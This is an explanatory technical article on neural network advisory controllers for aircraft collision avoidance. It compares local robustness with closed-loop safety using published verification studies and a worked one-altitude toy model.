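# Local robustness and closed-loop safety of neural network collision-avoidance controllers

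## How a neural network came to give collision-avoidance advice

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and, in the last minute or so before a possible collision, advises the pilot or autopilot how to manoeuvre. It is the final layer of protection, after route and altitude planning and air traffic control. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which came into wide use in the mid-1990s. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, bases its decisions on a very large table of numbers, and since 2016 researchers have experimented with replacing the table with a neural network.

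Those networks are small and their job is easy to state, so they have become a standard test case for showing that a learned controller is safe. Much of the work concerns two properties. Local robustness means that the network's advice stays the same when its input changes slightly. Closed-loop safety means that an aircraft that keeps following the advice can never come too close to another. A network can have either property without the other because of what it computes and what happens once an aircraft acts on its output.

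### One encounter

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the controller, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. For a controller that steers left and right, seven quantities describe their encounter. Five give the horizontal geometry: the range ρ between the two aircraft, the bearing θ of the intruder measured from the ownship's nose, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. The sixth is τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Designers reduce the vertical dimension to this one number because the details of climb and descent matter little to a controller that can only turn. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps the controller avoid changing its advice from one second to the next.

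Each second, the controller issues one of five commands, called advisories. "Clear of conflict" leaves the ownship's course unrestricted. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" call for 3 degrees per second.

The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, or NMAC, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. For the horizontal systems, which assume vertical separation is already lost, an NMAC is a horizontal separation under 500 ft. The NMAC is a stand-in for a collision that lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review of the field, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten.

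### A table that weighs collisions against needless alerts

TCAS runs on hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, checks how soon and how closely they will pass, and picks a climb or descent from a list. The rules have worked well, but they interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and as traffic grew denser they produced many alerts that pilots did not need. So the designers of ACAS X instead wrote down what they wanted from the system and had a computer work out the best advisory for every situation.

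The formal tool is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions (here the advisories), a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The rewards are mostly penalties. An NMAC costs a great deal, while an alert costs a little, as does reversing a turn or strengthening one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation that turns these ingredients into a score Q for each state s and advisory a:

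$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

R is the reward for the coming second, T is the probability of arriving in state s′, and γ is a discount factor that keeps the sum finite. The last term assumes that the controller will choose the best advisory from then on. This method, dynamic programming, can start when τ reaches zero, when it is clear whether the aircraft are too close, and work backwards in time. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, each aircraft turns at its average rate with probability 0.5 and at each of the two extremes with probability 0.25, so a given state and advisory can lead to up to nine successor states.

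The resulting policy can look odd. In a small example with only a climb, a descent and no advisory, the review by Katz and colleagues shows a region next to the intruder where the optimal choice is to give no advisory, because no manoeuvre can prevent the collision and an alert would only add a penalty. When the intruder is further away and nearly level with the ownship, it can also be better to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher. A table made this way is optimal on average under the probabilities its designers assumed, but that does not guarantee that every possible flight path from every state avoids an NMAC.

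### Why a network replaced the table

Dynamic programming produced a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes for ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how thinning the grid where scores vary smoothly made the table 180 times smaller. That still left 120 million states with five scores each, which take up more than 2 GB. Modern computers can easily store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the older equipment already in service is better suited to something under 120 MB. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) had proposed using a deep neural network as a compressed copy of the table. In the 2018 experiments, a 2.4 MB network chose a different advisory from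 the table at about 2% of states, while decision trees of up to 100 MB did so at more than 6%.

The network outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the controller chooses the advisory with the best score. Training a network to output only the best advisory would be simpler, but ACAS X also uses the scores in other ways. Because sensors leave the true state uncertain, it averages the scores over a weighted set of plausible states. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores that each would produce alone. During flight, it also adjusts the scores with "online costs" that discourage, for instance, ending a strong turn too early.

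A network whose scores are nearly correct can still give the wrong advice, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can reverse their order. Ordinary training penalises an error of a given size equally in either direction. Julian and colleagues instead penalised an error more heavily if it undervalued the best advisory or overvalued one of the others. In the 2019 version, with five advisories, these harmful errors count at least 40 times as much as harmless ones of the same size, and undervaluing the best advisory counts at least 160 times as much. This penalty also widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so online costs no longer shifted the advice as their designers intended. Julian and colleagues therefore had to include those costs when determining the best advisory during training.

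The single large network was also too slow. It took 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup, and a busy encounter with up to 30 intruders can require hundreds of evaluations within one second. So the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine τ values and five previous advisories, and ran only the relevant one. This took slightly less time than the table lookup. In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks had about as many NMACs as the table, though they reversed their turn advice somewhat more often.

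### The loop from advisory to next input

In HorizontalCAS, one of the research systems described below, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. Suppose, for example, that the intruder is 5,000 ft dead ahead and flying straight at the ownship, τ is 20 seconds, and the previous advisory was clear of conflict. If strong left gets the best score, and the ownship turns left at 3 degrees per second for one second while the intruder holds its course, the range falls to about 4,615 ft. The intruder is then about 3 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, its relative heading has gone from 180 to 177 degrees, and τ is 19 seconds.

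These new values are the input for the next second. Because the previous advisory is now strong left, a different network processes them. HorizontalCAS has networks for only eight values of τ and rounds down, so 19 seconds counts as 15. The system is called a closed loop because the controller's output helps determine both its next input and which network processes it. A statement about one evaluation, such as "for inputs in this set the network advises a right turn", is an open-loop property and does not cover what the aircraft does afterwards.

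### ReLU networks and the tools that check them

All the networks in question are of the same simple type. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes the results through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The final layer has no ReLU and outputs the scores. If we knew which units were passing their numbers on and which were blocking them, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula. The analysis is difficult because a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 such patterns.

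A network verification tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and searches the region for an input that breaks the claim. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that testing would miss. The search can also run out of time before doing either. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that leaves most of the on-or-off choices open until it has to make them, and applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It proved, for example, that one network advises strong right throughout a specified region in which the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Later studies of these controllers mostly use two other tools, Marabou and ReluVal. ReluVal is fast on small regions because it carries bounds symbolically from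 layer to layer.

### Four sets of networks and their standing

Four systems recur in the research. The first is the set of ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues tested in 2017. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained another set for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. Because the ACAS X tables were not all public, Julian and Kochenderfer also built two open systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. VerticalCAS has nine climb and descent advisories instead of turn advisories, and its τ is the time until horizontal separation is lost.

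| System | Networks | Inputs to each network | Hidden layers | Storage, table to networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 45 | range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds | 6, with 300 ReLUs in all | over 2 GB to under 3 MB |
| ACAS sXu prototype | 50 | intruder position (x, y), relative heading, both speeds | 5 of 30 units | about 2 GB to 792 kB |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | range, bearing, relative heading | 5 of 25 units | 40.6 MB to 442 kB |
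| VerticalCAS | 9 | relative altitude, ownship vertical rate, τ | 5 of 25 units | 1.22 GB to 103 kB |

The VerticalCAS figure makes the network look slightly better than it should, because the table covers a range of vertical rates for the intruder, while the networks assume an intruder in level flight. The original papers also differ in the sign of the scores. Julian and his co-authors usually treat them as rewards, so the highest score is best, while the Reluplex and ACAS sXu papers treat them as costs, so the lowest is best.

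None of these networks is the decision logic of a certified product. The ACAS Xu and sXu networks copy early prototype tables, and Julian and Kochenderfer call their own two systems "notional". The official logic has developed separately. RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE each issued an ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, and EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) contains the algorithm description. The American version, DO-386, now has regulatory backing, as the FAA's March status report (2026) links it to an order on detect-and-avoid equipment signed on 26 February 2026. According to RTCA's *SC147 WG75 Minutes 2024 10 03* (2025), the committees planned to approve a revision in the first half of 2026. ACAS Xr, which extends the family to helicopters, still had no document number when the FAA (2026) reported in June.

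For encounters between two small drones, the current specification from ASTM International (2025) uses a smaller NMAC distance than the 500 ft that Irfan and colleagues used, so a separation that counts as a failure in their study may not count as one under the specification.

The standardised version of ACAS X looks up its advice in a table. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues mention neural compression only as something recent work has explored, and they expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. Irfan and colleagues reported that the table version of ACAS sXu had flown on a small drone, but that a flight test of the network version was still only planned.

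## What local robustness says and how it is measured

Local robustness is an open-loop property of a single network. Write N(x) for the advisory that the network scores best at input x. The network is locally robust at a point x₀, with radius ε, if

$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0).$$

Local robustness at x₀ means that every input within distance ε of x₀ gets the same advisory as x₀. Researchers measure this distance in several ways. In their Reluplex tests, Katz and colleagues measured it as the largest change in any one input, so range, bearing, heading and both speeds may all shift by up to ε at once. The inputs are rescaled to a common scale, so ε has no units.

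An input within the radius that gets a different advisory is called an adversarial input. The name comes from work on image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly to change its label. In a collision-avoidance controller, a small sensor error could change the advisory even without an attacker.

The networks learn from a finite set of table entries but must give advice for all the inputs in between. Checking their behaviour there normally requires someone to specify what each network should do. Robustness can be checked without such a specification, because sudden jumps in output are undesirable in almost any network. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives this as one reason for studying robustness.

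### Why every useful controller fails somewhere

A controller that gives more than one advisory has decision boundaries, and it must fail the test near them. Suppose a network advises a left turn when a nearby intruder is to the right of the nose and a right turn when it is to the left. If the intruder is half a degree to the right, a one-degree change in bearing can reverse the advice. A perfect copy of the table would fail in the same way if the table had the same boundary. A network fails at every point closer than ε to a boundary, so the failures form a band on both sides of it.

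*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019) points out that a network that is robust at every point must always give the same advisory. Any two inputs can be joined by a line, which can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The advisory cannot change at any step, so it is the same at both ends.

This makes it hard to choose ε. We want a large radius deep inside a region where the advice should be constant, but even a tiny one may be acceptable near a boundary. A verification tool can instead search for the largest radius at which the network passes, which is the distance from the point to the network's nearest decision boundary, but someone still has to decide whether that distance is large enough.

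A network may also fail a robustness test by correctly changing its answer. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, tested a Boeing network that predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. The network passed at every radius tried around 50 points from safe encounters. Of 50 points from encounters that ended in a collision, it failed at 2 with the smallest radius and 5 with the largest. The researchers suspect that the larger radii included situations where no collision would happen. When they varied one input at a time, the ground vehicle's speed caused the most failures, and a slower vehicle can indeed turn a collision into a miss.

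### Stable advice can be wrong

The definition compares the network's advice at nearby inputs only with its own advice at x₀. If a network advises "clear of conflict" at every input within ε of a point where the intruder is close, dead ahead and approaching, it is robust at that point but wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A network can also give the right advice at a point without being robust there, because a decision boundary is near. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a measure called verified-robust accuracy, the share of test points at which a network is both correct and provably robust.

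The usual standard of correctness for collision-avoidance networks is the lookup table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with lookup tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of the states where the table gives clear of conflict, but at only 57% to 70% of those where it requires a turn. High overall agreement can therefore hide many mismatches at the states where the advice matters most. Some of the disagreement may arise because the networks learned from an early table, whereas the five tables in the comparison have about 450 million states in total, almost four times as many.

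These figures measure agreement only at the table's own states, not what the network does between them. A network could match the table at two neighbouring states and give different advice halfway between. It could also give the same wrong advice across the whole area and be perfectly robust.

Agreement across a whole region is a stronger requirement, and checking it takes a verification tool. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked, among other requirements, that a network would advise only weak left or clear of conflict when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was weak left. After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input that violated this requirement. The counterexample confirmed a mismatch between the network and the table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Requirements of this kind specify which advisories are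 permitted, whereas local robustness accepts any advisory as long as it does not change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties from 2017 as test problems, on the same 45 networks.

### Smooth scores

Some studies use the word "robust" for a condition on the five scores instead of the advisory. Write Q_a(x) for the network's score for advisory a, and κ for the change we are willing to accept. The condition is then

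$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |Q_a(x) - Q_a(x_0)| < \kappa \quad \text{for every advisory } a.$$

A network that meets this condition can still change its advisory where its two best scores are nearly equal. It can also keep the same advisory while breaking the condition, if all five scores rise steeply together. Whether meeting the condition guarantees a constant advisory depends on the gap between the best and second-best scores at x₀. If that gap is at least 2κ, the advisory stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, because no score can move by as much as κ.

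Katz and colleagues preferred this version because it still makes sense near a boundary, where the advisory may change but the scores should not jump. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five points with ε = 0.018. The network failed at two points with κ = 0.01, at one with κ = 0.02, and at none with κ = 0.03. The last proof for the most difficult point took more than ten hours on one machine and about two and a half on five. They also defined a global version that compares every pair of nearby inputs in a region. For this, the tool must analyze two copies of the network together, and at the time it worked only for networks with a few dozen units.

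Ren and colleagues calculated exactly how much a score could change, instead of testing whether the change stayed within a chosen limit. At one of their points, with ε = 0.01, the clear-of-conflict score moved by at most 0.0000065. Working backwards, they found that keeping the change within 0.000003 required a radius of about 0.0046.

Smooth scores have some value, since ACAS X uses them for more than picking the best advisory. But the aircraft follows the advisory, and we cannot tell from a bound on the scores alone whether the advisory will change.

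### Tests at single points

Katz and colleagues tested whether the advisory of one ACAS Xu network was robust at five points, using five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, the network was robust at every radius. At the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Larger neighbourhoods took far longer to check, because fewer ReLUs stay in one state throughout them. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius and about four hours at the largest.

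When Ren and colleagues repeated the test at the same five points with their own method, the network's advisory was "clear of conflict" at all five. If Katz and colleagues used the same network, which seems likely, their robustness results include no turn advisories. Five points are very few anyway, and these appear to come from the part of the input space that the networks reproduce best. Ren and colleagues' method gave a definite answer at all five points for ε = 0.005 but at only one for ε = 0.025. The other four were "unknown" because the method compared the range of each score separately and the ranges overlapped.

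A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether robustness fails in one corner of a neighbourhood or in half of it. *DEM* (2024), a method for certifying network outputs in aerospace, therefore uses a probabilistic score for each point. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applied a similar idea to an ACAS Xu network. For each of 25 random inputs, five per advisory, it let range and bearing vary by up to 5% of their span and computed bounds on the probability of each advisory. The calculations took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Such a probability depends on how we assume the errors are distributed, and it describes only one neighbourhood. *gRoMA* (2023) notes that local robustness in general has this second limitation, and estimates a score for a whole category of inputs instead.

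### Clusters of training points

Another way to cover more of the input space is to use the training data to pick regions where the advice ought to be constant. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) started with about 2.66 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network. It grouped nearby inputs and kept splitting any group that contained more than one advisory, which left 7,100 groups with at least two members. It then defined a ball around each group's centre. To stay clear of the group's edges, it set the radius r to the members' average distance from the centre instead of the greatest distance.

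They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest groups for up to 12 hours each, taking one wrong advisory at a time. This gives a partial result called targeted robustness: even if the tool cannot rule out every change, it may prove that, say, strong left never turns into strong right. In 18 groups, it ruled out every wrong advisory. In nine more it ruled out some of them before time ran out, and in three it settled nothing. In six groups it found adversarial inputs. (The published counts add up to 36, not 40.)

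Each of the 18 proofs covers only about 5% of the volume of the ball of radius r. Reluplex cannot handle ordinary straight-line distance, so the proofs limit the sum of the absolute changes in the five inputs to r. The inputs within this limit form a diamond-shaped region inside the ball.

For the six groups with adversarial inputs, the network's developers supplied a further test. An adversarial input should have the same relative heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network gets right, so that only range and bearing differ. No such input was found in two groups. In the other four, the network gave wrong advisories, such as strong left instead of strong right, or strong right instead of clear of conflict. The system's experts accepted these as valid errors but regarded them as short-range or border cases of little importance. This fits what we would expect near a boundary, where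 two advisories have almost the same score. But the experts were judging individual inputs, since DeepSafe does not follow the aircraft after the wrong advisory.

### Measuring robustness by volume

The most extensive measurement is by Irfan and colleagues (2020), on their ACAS sXu networks. They measured 45 of the 50 networks, leaving out the five whose training data contained only the "clear of conflict" advisory. Each of the 45 had more than 810,000 training points, too many to check one by one, so they combined the points into boxes.

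They first grouped neighbouring training points with the same advisory, which gave between 196 and 7,252 groups per network. They then covered each group with boxes, where a box is a lower and an upper limit on each of the five inputs. An algorithm took the points one at a time and enlarged an existing box to include each new point, provided the enlarged box contained no training point from outside the group. If no existing box could be enlarged this way, the algorithm started a new one. Most networks ended up with tens of thousands of boxes, roughly a tenth of the number of training points.

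Next came the verification tool, Marabou. For each of the four advisories other than the box's own, the researchers had it search the box for an input where that advisory scored at least as well. If it found none for any of the four, the whole box was robust. Otherwise they cut the box into four pieces and repeated the search in each. They kept cutting until a failing piece spanned no more than 5% of the full range of every input, and counted that piece as non-robust. The result for a box H is its robust volume ratio,

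$$r(H) = \frac{V(H) - V(A)}{V(H)},$$

where V is volume and A is the collection of failing pieces. The ratio lets a large box with a small flaw keep most of its credit. In one of the largest clear-of-conflict boxes, for instance, the network gave other advice in only a few small areas.

Irfan and colleagues applied this to a random sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. Nearly all the boxes took less than 20 minutes to check, and the median time was 3 seconds. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the volume checked, and the mean was 97.68%. Of the 45 networks, 41 scored above 95%, three more scored above 80%, and the worst scored 67.03%. Every network had some adversarial inputs, but the same study proved, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move, that no NMAC was reachable with these networks.

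### What the percentages cover

Each box takes its label from the table, so the measure mixes robustness, meaning that the network's advice stays the same throughout the box, with agreement with the table. If a box is labeled strong left and the network advises weak left at every input in it, the box counts as 0% robust even though the advice never changes. The 67.03% for the worst network could come from advice that changes within a box, advice that consistently differs from the table, or both.

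The boxes also leave gaps. Each box ends at its outermost training points, so the strip between two boxes with different advisories belongs to neither. Irfan and colleagues intended this, because the decision boundary runs through that strip and a robustness test there would fail even if the network were correct. But the method also leaves out strips between boxes with the same advisory, where the advice should be constant. The researchers left a second pass over these strips to later work. The percentages are therefore shares of the volume inside the boxes, and they exclude the places where the advice is most likely to change.

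The rule for when to stop cutting has the opposite effect on the scores. A piece that spans 5% of the full range counts as entirely non-robust even if the network fails at only one input in it. On the scale of the original table, such a piece covers about 1,800 ft of distance, 18 degrees of bearing and 60 ft/s of intruder speed. Finer cutting could only raise the scores.

We therefore cannot treat 99.66% as an upper or lower bound on the median network's robustness over its whole input space. It is also not the probability of good advice in flight, because aircraft visit some parts of the input space more often than others. The measurement does show that there are large regions of constant, table-like advice, and that one network scores well below the others.

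### Allowing neighbouring advisories to mix

Leino and Fredrikson propose two ways for a definition of local robustness to permit harmless changes of advice. In the simpler one, the network may return its top few answers as a set, which must stay the same although the order within it may change. The size of the set has to be flexible because a network with a stable top answer can have an unstable top two, for example if it ranks strong left clearly first while weak left and clear of conflict are nearly tied for second. Leino and Fredrikson therefore accept a point if the top k answers are stable for at least one k up to a chosen limit.

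Their second definition, affinity robustness, also restricts which answers may appear together. The designer lists groups of acceptable companions, called affinity sets. Let F^k(x) be the k best-scoring advisories at x. A point passes if, for some k and some affinity set S,

$$F^k(x_0) \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad \forall x:\ \|x-x_0\| \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow F^k(x) = F^k(x_0).$$

For ACAS Xu, the sets are the pairs of adjacent advisories: strong left with weak left, weak left with clear of conflict, and the same on the right. Leino and Fredrikson certify a point by bounding how fast the difference between two scores can change. If every advisory in the set leads every advisory outside it by more than ε times that bound, the set is the same for every input within distance ε of the point. This check takes one evaluation of the network, whereas the DeepSafe proofs took 7.6 hours on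 average.

A new network was trained for this purpose and tested with ε = 0.01. Its answer was both certified and correct at 74.9% of points. At 19.5%, it could not certify its answer and rejected the input. "Correct" means agreement with one of the public ACAS Xu networks, which supplied the labels because the original training data were not available, so the result does not measure agreement with the table. A controller that has to issue an advisory every second would also need a fallback for rejected inputs.

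Even under the relaxed test, points near some boundaries that a good controller needs must fail. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified regions where the intruder is directly ahead. If the advice inside such a region switches from a left turn to a right turn, the two turns must meet at a boundary with no neutral advisory between them. Left and right turns are not an adjacent pair, so points near that boundary fail, as they do under the original definition. They would pass only if the test treated left and right as interchangeable.

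## What closed-loop safety says, and why neither property implies the other

Closed-loop safety is a property of the controller and the aircraft together. To define it, write s for the whole state of an encounter, including τ and the previous advisory, and N(s) for the advisory the controller issues there. One second later, the state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, N(s_t),\, w_t).$$

Here f is the model of how the aircraft move. The disturbance w covers whatever the controller does not decide, such as a turn by the intruder or a pilot who turns slightly faster than advised. Let S₀ be the set of allowed starting states, W the set of permitted disturbances and U the set of NMAC states. The system is safe if

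$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \ \forall w_0, w_1, \ldots \in W,\ \ \forall t \ge 0:\quad s_t \notin U.$$

Each "for all" asks a lot, and each depends on a set that somebody has to choose.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, let an encounter start at any separation above 60,760 ft, just beyond the distance at which the ACAS Xu networks take over. The aircraft have to start some distance apart because no controller can prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if they start 600 ft apart and head-on. The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, on any headings. A path is a sequence of states one second apart, and the system is unsafe if even one path leads from an allowed starting state to an NMAC.

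The disturbances form a set with no probabilities attached, so a very unlikely one counts as much as a common one. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer had to allow a narrower range of disturbances in their safety proofs than in the decision process that produced their tables. In the VerticalCAS table, an ownship with no alert may accelerate up or down at up to 10.7 ft/s², while the proofs start from a limit of 3 ft/s². The intruder must also be limited, because no controller would be safe if W allowed an intruder that could outmanoeuvre the ownship and chase it.

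The last quantifier has no end date. Two aircraft on similar courses can stay close horizontally long after τ reaches zero, so a proof that stops at that moment may stop too early. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, write the requirement in a logic designed for programs that control physical systems:

$$\phi \rightarrow [(\alpha_{\text{ctrl}};\ \alpha_{\text{plant}})^{*}]\,\psi$$

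φ describes the allowed starting states, α_ctrl is one decision by the controller, α_plant is the motion that follows, and ψ means no collision. The star repeats these two steps any number of times, and the square brackets require ψ to hold after every possible run. Teuber and colleagues give the example of a car's cruise control, which should be safe however long the trip is.

"All times" also includes the moments between decisions. Teuber and colleagues' formula covers them, because the motion may stop at any point before the next decision. Bak and Tran check for an NMAC only once a second, and note that standard methods could extend their analysis to continuous time. The difference could matter at the highest speeds they allow, because two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000-ft width of the NMAC zone in less than half a second.

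### Imagined inputs and visited states

Local robustness requires N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within ε of x₀. Each such x is a hypothetical substitute for x₀ at the same instant, whereas the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in the safety formula follow one another in time and are often far apart. In the HorizontalCAS example, the range fell by about 385 ft in one second.

The robustness formula contains neither f nor U. If the ownship could turn only half as fast, or if regulators doubled the NMAC distance, every robustness result for the network would stay the same, but a safe system could become unsafe. The safety formula includes no comparison of the advice at two neighbouring inputs, so a controller can change its advice any number of times and still be safe, provided that no path ends in an NMAC.

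Other open-loop properties have the same limitation, and Julian and Kochenderfer call the simple ones sanity checks. An open-loop check can prove safety if its requirement, unlike local robustness, is derived from the aircraft's dynamics. Teuber and colleagues do this by first proving which advisories are admissible, meaning that they keep the aircraft within a set of safe states, and then checking that the network always chooses an admissible one.

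### A model with one altitude

The following model illustrates the difference and is small enough to work out by hand. It is loosely based on VerticalCAS and does not describe any real controller.

Let h be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's. At the start, h can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000 ft, and τ is 21 seconds. The intruder flies level. Each second the controller advises "climb", which lowers h by 25 ft, "descend", which raises it by 25 ft, or "clear of conflict", which leaves it unchanged. VerticalCAS's ordinary climb and descend advisories use the same rate, 1,500 ft per minute, although a real aircraft would need time to reach it. If |h| is under 100 ft when τ reaches zero, the aircraft collide. Otherwise, we assume they fly apart and cannot collide later. There are no disturbances, and the controller knows h exactly.

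The controller climbs if h is at most 0 and descends otherwise. It can change h by 525 ft in 21 seconds, so from h = 0 the ownship ends 525 ft above the intruder. No other start ends closer than that, so the system is safe. It is not robust at h = 0, however, because the advice changes there.

### The same error in two places

Now suppose training has left a small pocket of wrong advice, from h = −310 to h = −290, where the controller advises "descend" when it should advise "climb". From h = 0, the ownship climbs for 12 seconds and reaches h = −300, inside the pocket. It descends for a second, leaves the pocket at h = −275, climbs back into it, and keeps alternating until τ reaches zero. The aircraft end 275 ft apart, having lost almost half their separation, but they do not collide.

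If we move the pocket to between −110 and −90, the ownship enters it after four seconds and from then on alternates between h = −100 and h = −75. At τ = 0 the aircraft are 75 ft apart, which is a collision.

| Seconds elapsed | h, no pocket | h, pocket at −310 to −290 | h, pocket at −110 to −90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 5 | −125 | −125 | −75 |
| 12 | −300 | −300 | −100 |
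| 13 | −325 | −275 | −75 |
| 21 | −525 | −275 | −75 |

A system is safe only if every start is safe, so we have to check the rest. With the first pocket, an encounter that gets caught at some h between −310 and −290 ends either there or 25 ft higher. The smallest final separation is therefore 265 ft, for example from h = −40. Encounters that miss the pocket end further apart, so every start is safe.

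With the second pocket, the starts that lead to a collision cover 70 ft of the 2,000-ft range, or 3.5%. The controller is wrong at only 1% of inputs, but some encounters that begin outside the pocket drift into it. Others skip over it, because the pocket is 20 ft wide and each step is 25 ft. For example, an encounter that starts at h = −12 goes from −87 to −112 and ends with a separation of 537 ft. Simulating that start but not h = 0 would reveal no collision.

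The share of wrong advice is 1% for both controllers, and local robustness does not distinguish them either. With ε = 5 ft, the test fails within 5 ft of each decision boundary. Each controller has three boundaries, one at h = 0 and one at each edge of the pocket, so both fail at 1.5% of inputs. A volume measure like the one Irfan and colleagues used has the same limitation, because it measures how much of the input space fails but not where. The experts who thought the adversarial inputs found by Gopinath and colleagues were of little importance may well have been right, but this could not be determined from the size of the regions containing those inputs.

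A controller can even pass the robustness test at every state on the way to a collision. With the second pocket in place, an encounter that starts at h = −50 visits only h = −50, −75 and −100, and ends in a collision at −75. All three values are at least 10 ft from the nearest boundary, so the controller is robust at each with ε = 5 ft. The advice at −100 is wrong even though it is robust. Katz and colleagues sensibly suggested choosing test points at random from a distribution that represents the inputs a network will receive, but here even testing every visited state would not reveal the problem.

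### Robust everywhere, and a collision

Conversely, local robustness does not imply closed-loop safety. A controller that always advises "clear of conflict" is robust at every input for every ε because its advice never changes. If the aircraft start at h = 0, they stay at the same altitude and collide 21 seconds later.

A constant network can still be a harmless part of a larger system. Irfan and colleagues point out that a constant could replace each of the five ACAS sXu networks for the largest value of τ, where the table gives only "clear of conflict". The system switches to other networks as τ falls. The danger arises when the advice doesn't depend on the intruder at any point in the encounter.

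Any constant advice is unsafe, not just "clear of conflict", which amounts to having no collision-avoidance system at all. Any fixed programme of climbs and descents is also unsafe.

### Why safety requires a decision boundary

Suppose the controller's advice can depend on τ and the previous advisory, but not on h. It then issues the same 21 advisories in every encounter. Each changes h by −25, 0 or 25 ft, so together they change it by a fixed amount D, between −525 and 525 ft. An encounter that starts at h = −D, which is within the allowed range, ends in a collision at h = 0. Every encounter that starts less than 100 ft from −D also ends in a collision, and these starting values make up 10% of the range.

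For "always climb", D is −525. The ownship climbs into an intruder that starts 525 ft above it and would have passed at that distance if the controller had done nothing.

A controller that is safe over the whole range must therefore use h. For some τ and some previous advisory, it gives different advice at two values of h. A decision boundary lies between those values, and the controller cannot be robust near it.

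We can also show that encounters pass through such inputs. In a safe system, every encounter ends with the intruder at least 100 ft above or below the ownship. An encounter that starts at h = −1,000 must end with the intruder below, since 21 seconds are not enough to close the gap, and one that starts at h = 1,000 must end with it above. Between these values there must be two starting values of h, as close together as we like, that lead to opposite outcomes. The difference in h between these two encounters stays the same while they receive the same advisories, so at some point they must receive different ones. When they first do, h still differs only by the tiny initial amount, and τ and the previous advisory are the same in both. The controller is therefore not robust at a state that occurs in an encounter.

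The same reasoning applies to controllers that turn. If a controller's commands don't depend on the intruder, the aircraft flies the same track in every encounter. For any point on that track, some intruder flying straight would reach it at the same moment as the aircraft.

### Older versions of the argument

The idea that avoiding an obstacle requires an abrupt choice long predates these networks. In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag describes a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. Any rule that assigns the dog a direction at each position must switch from left to right somewhere. Sontag's result is about reaching a target, though, whereas a collision-avoidance system only has to avoid a collision.

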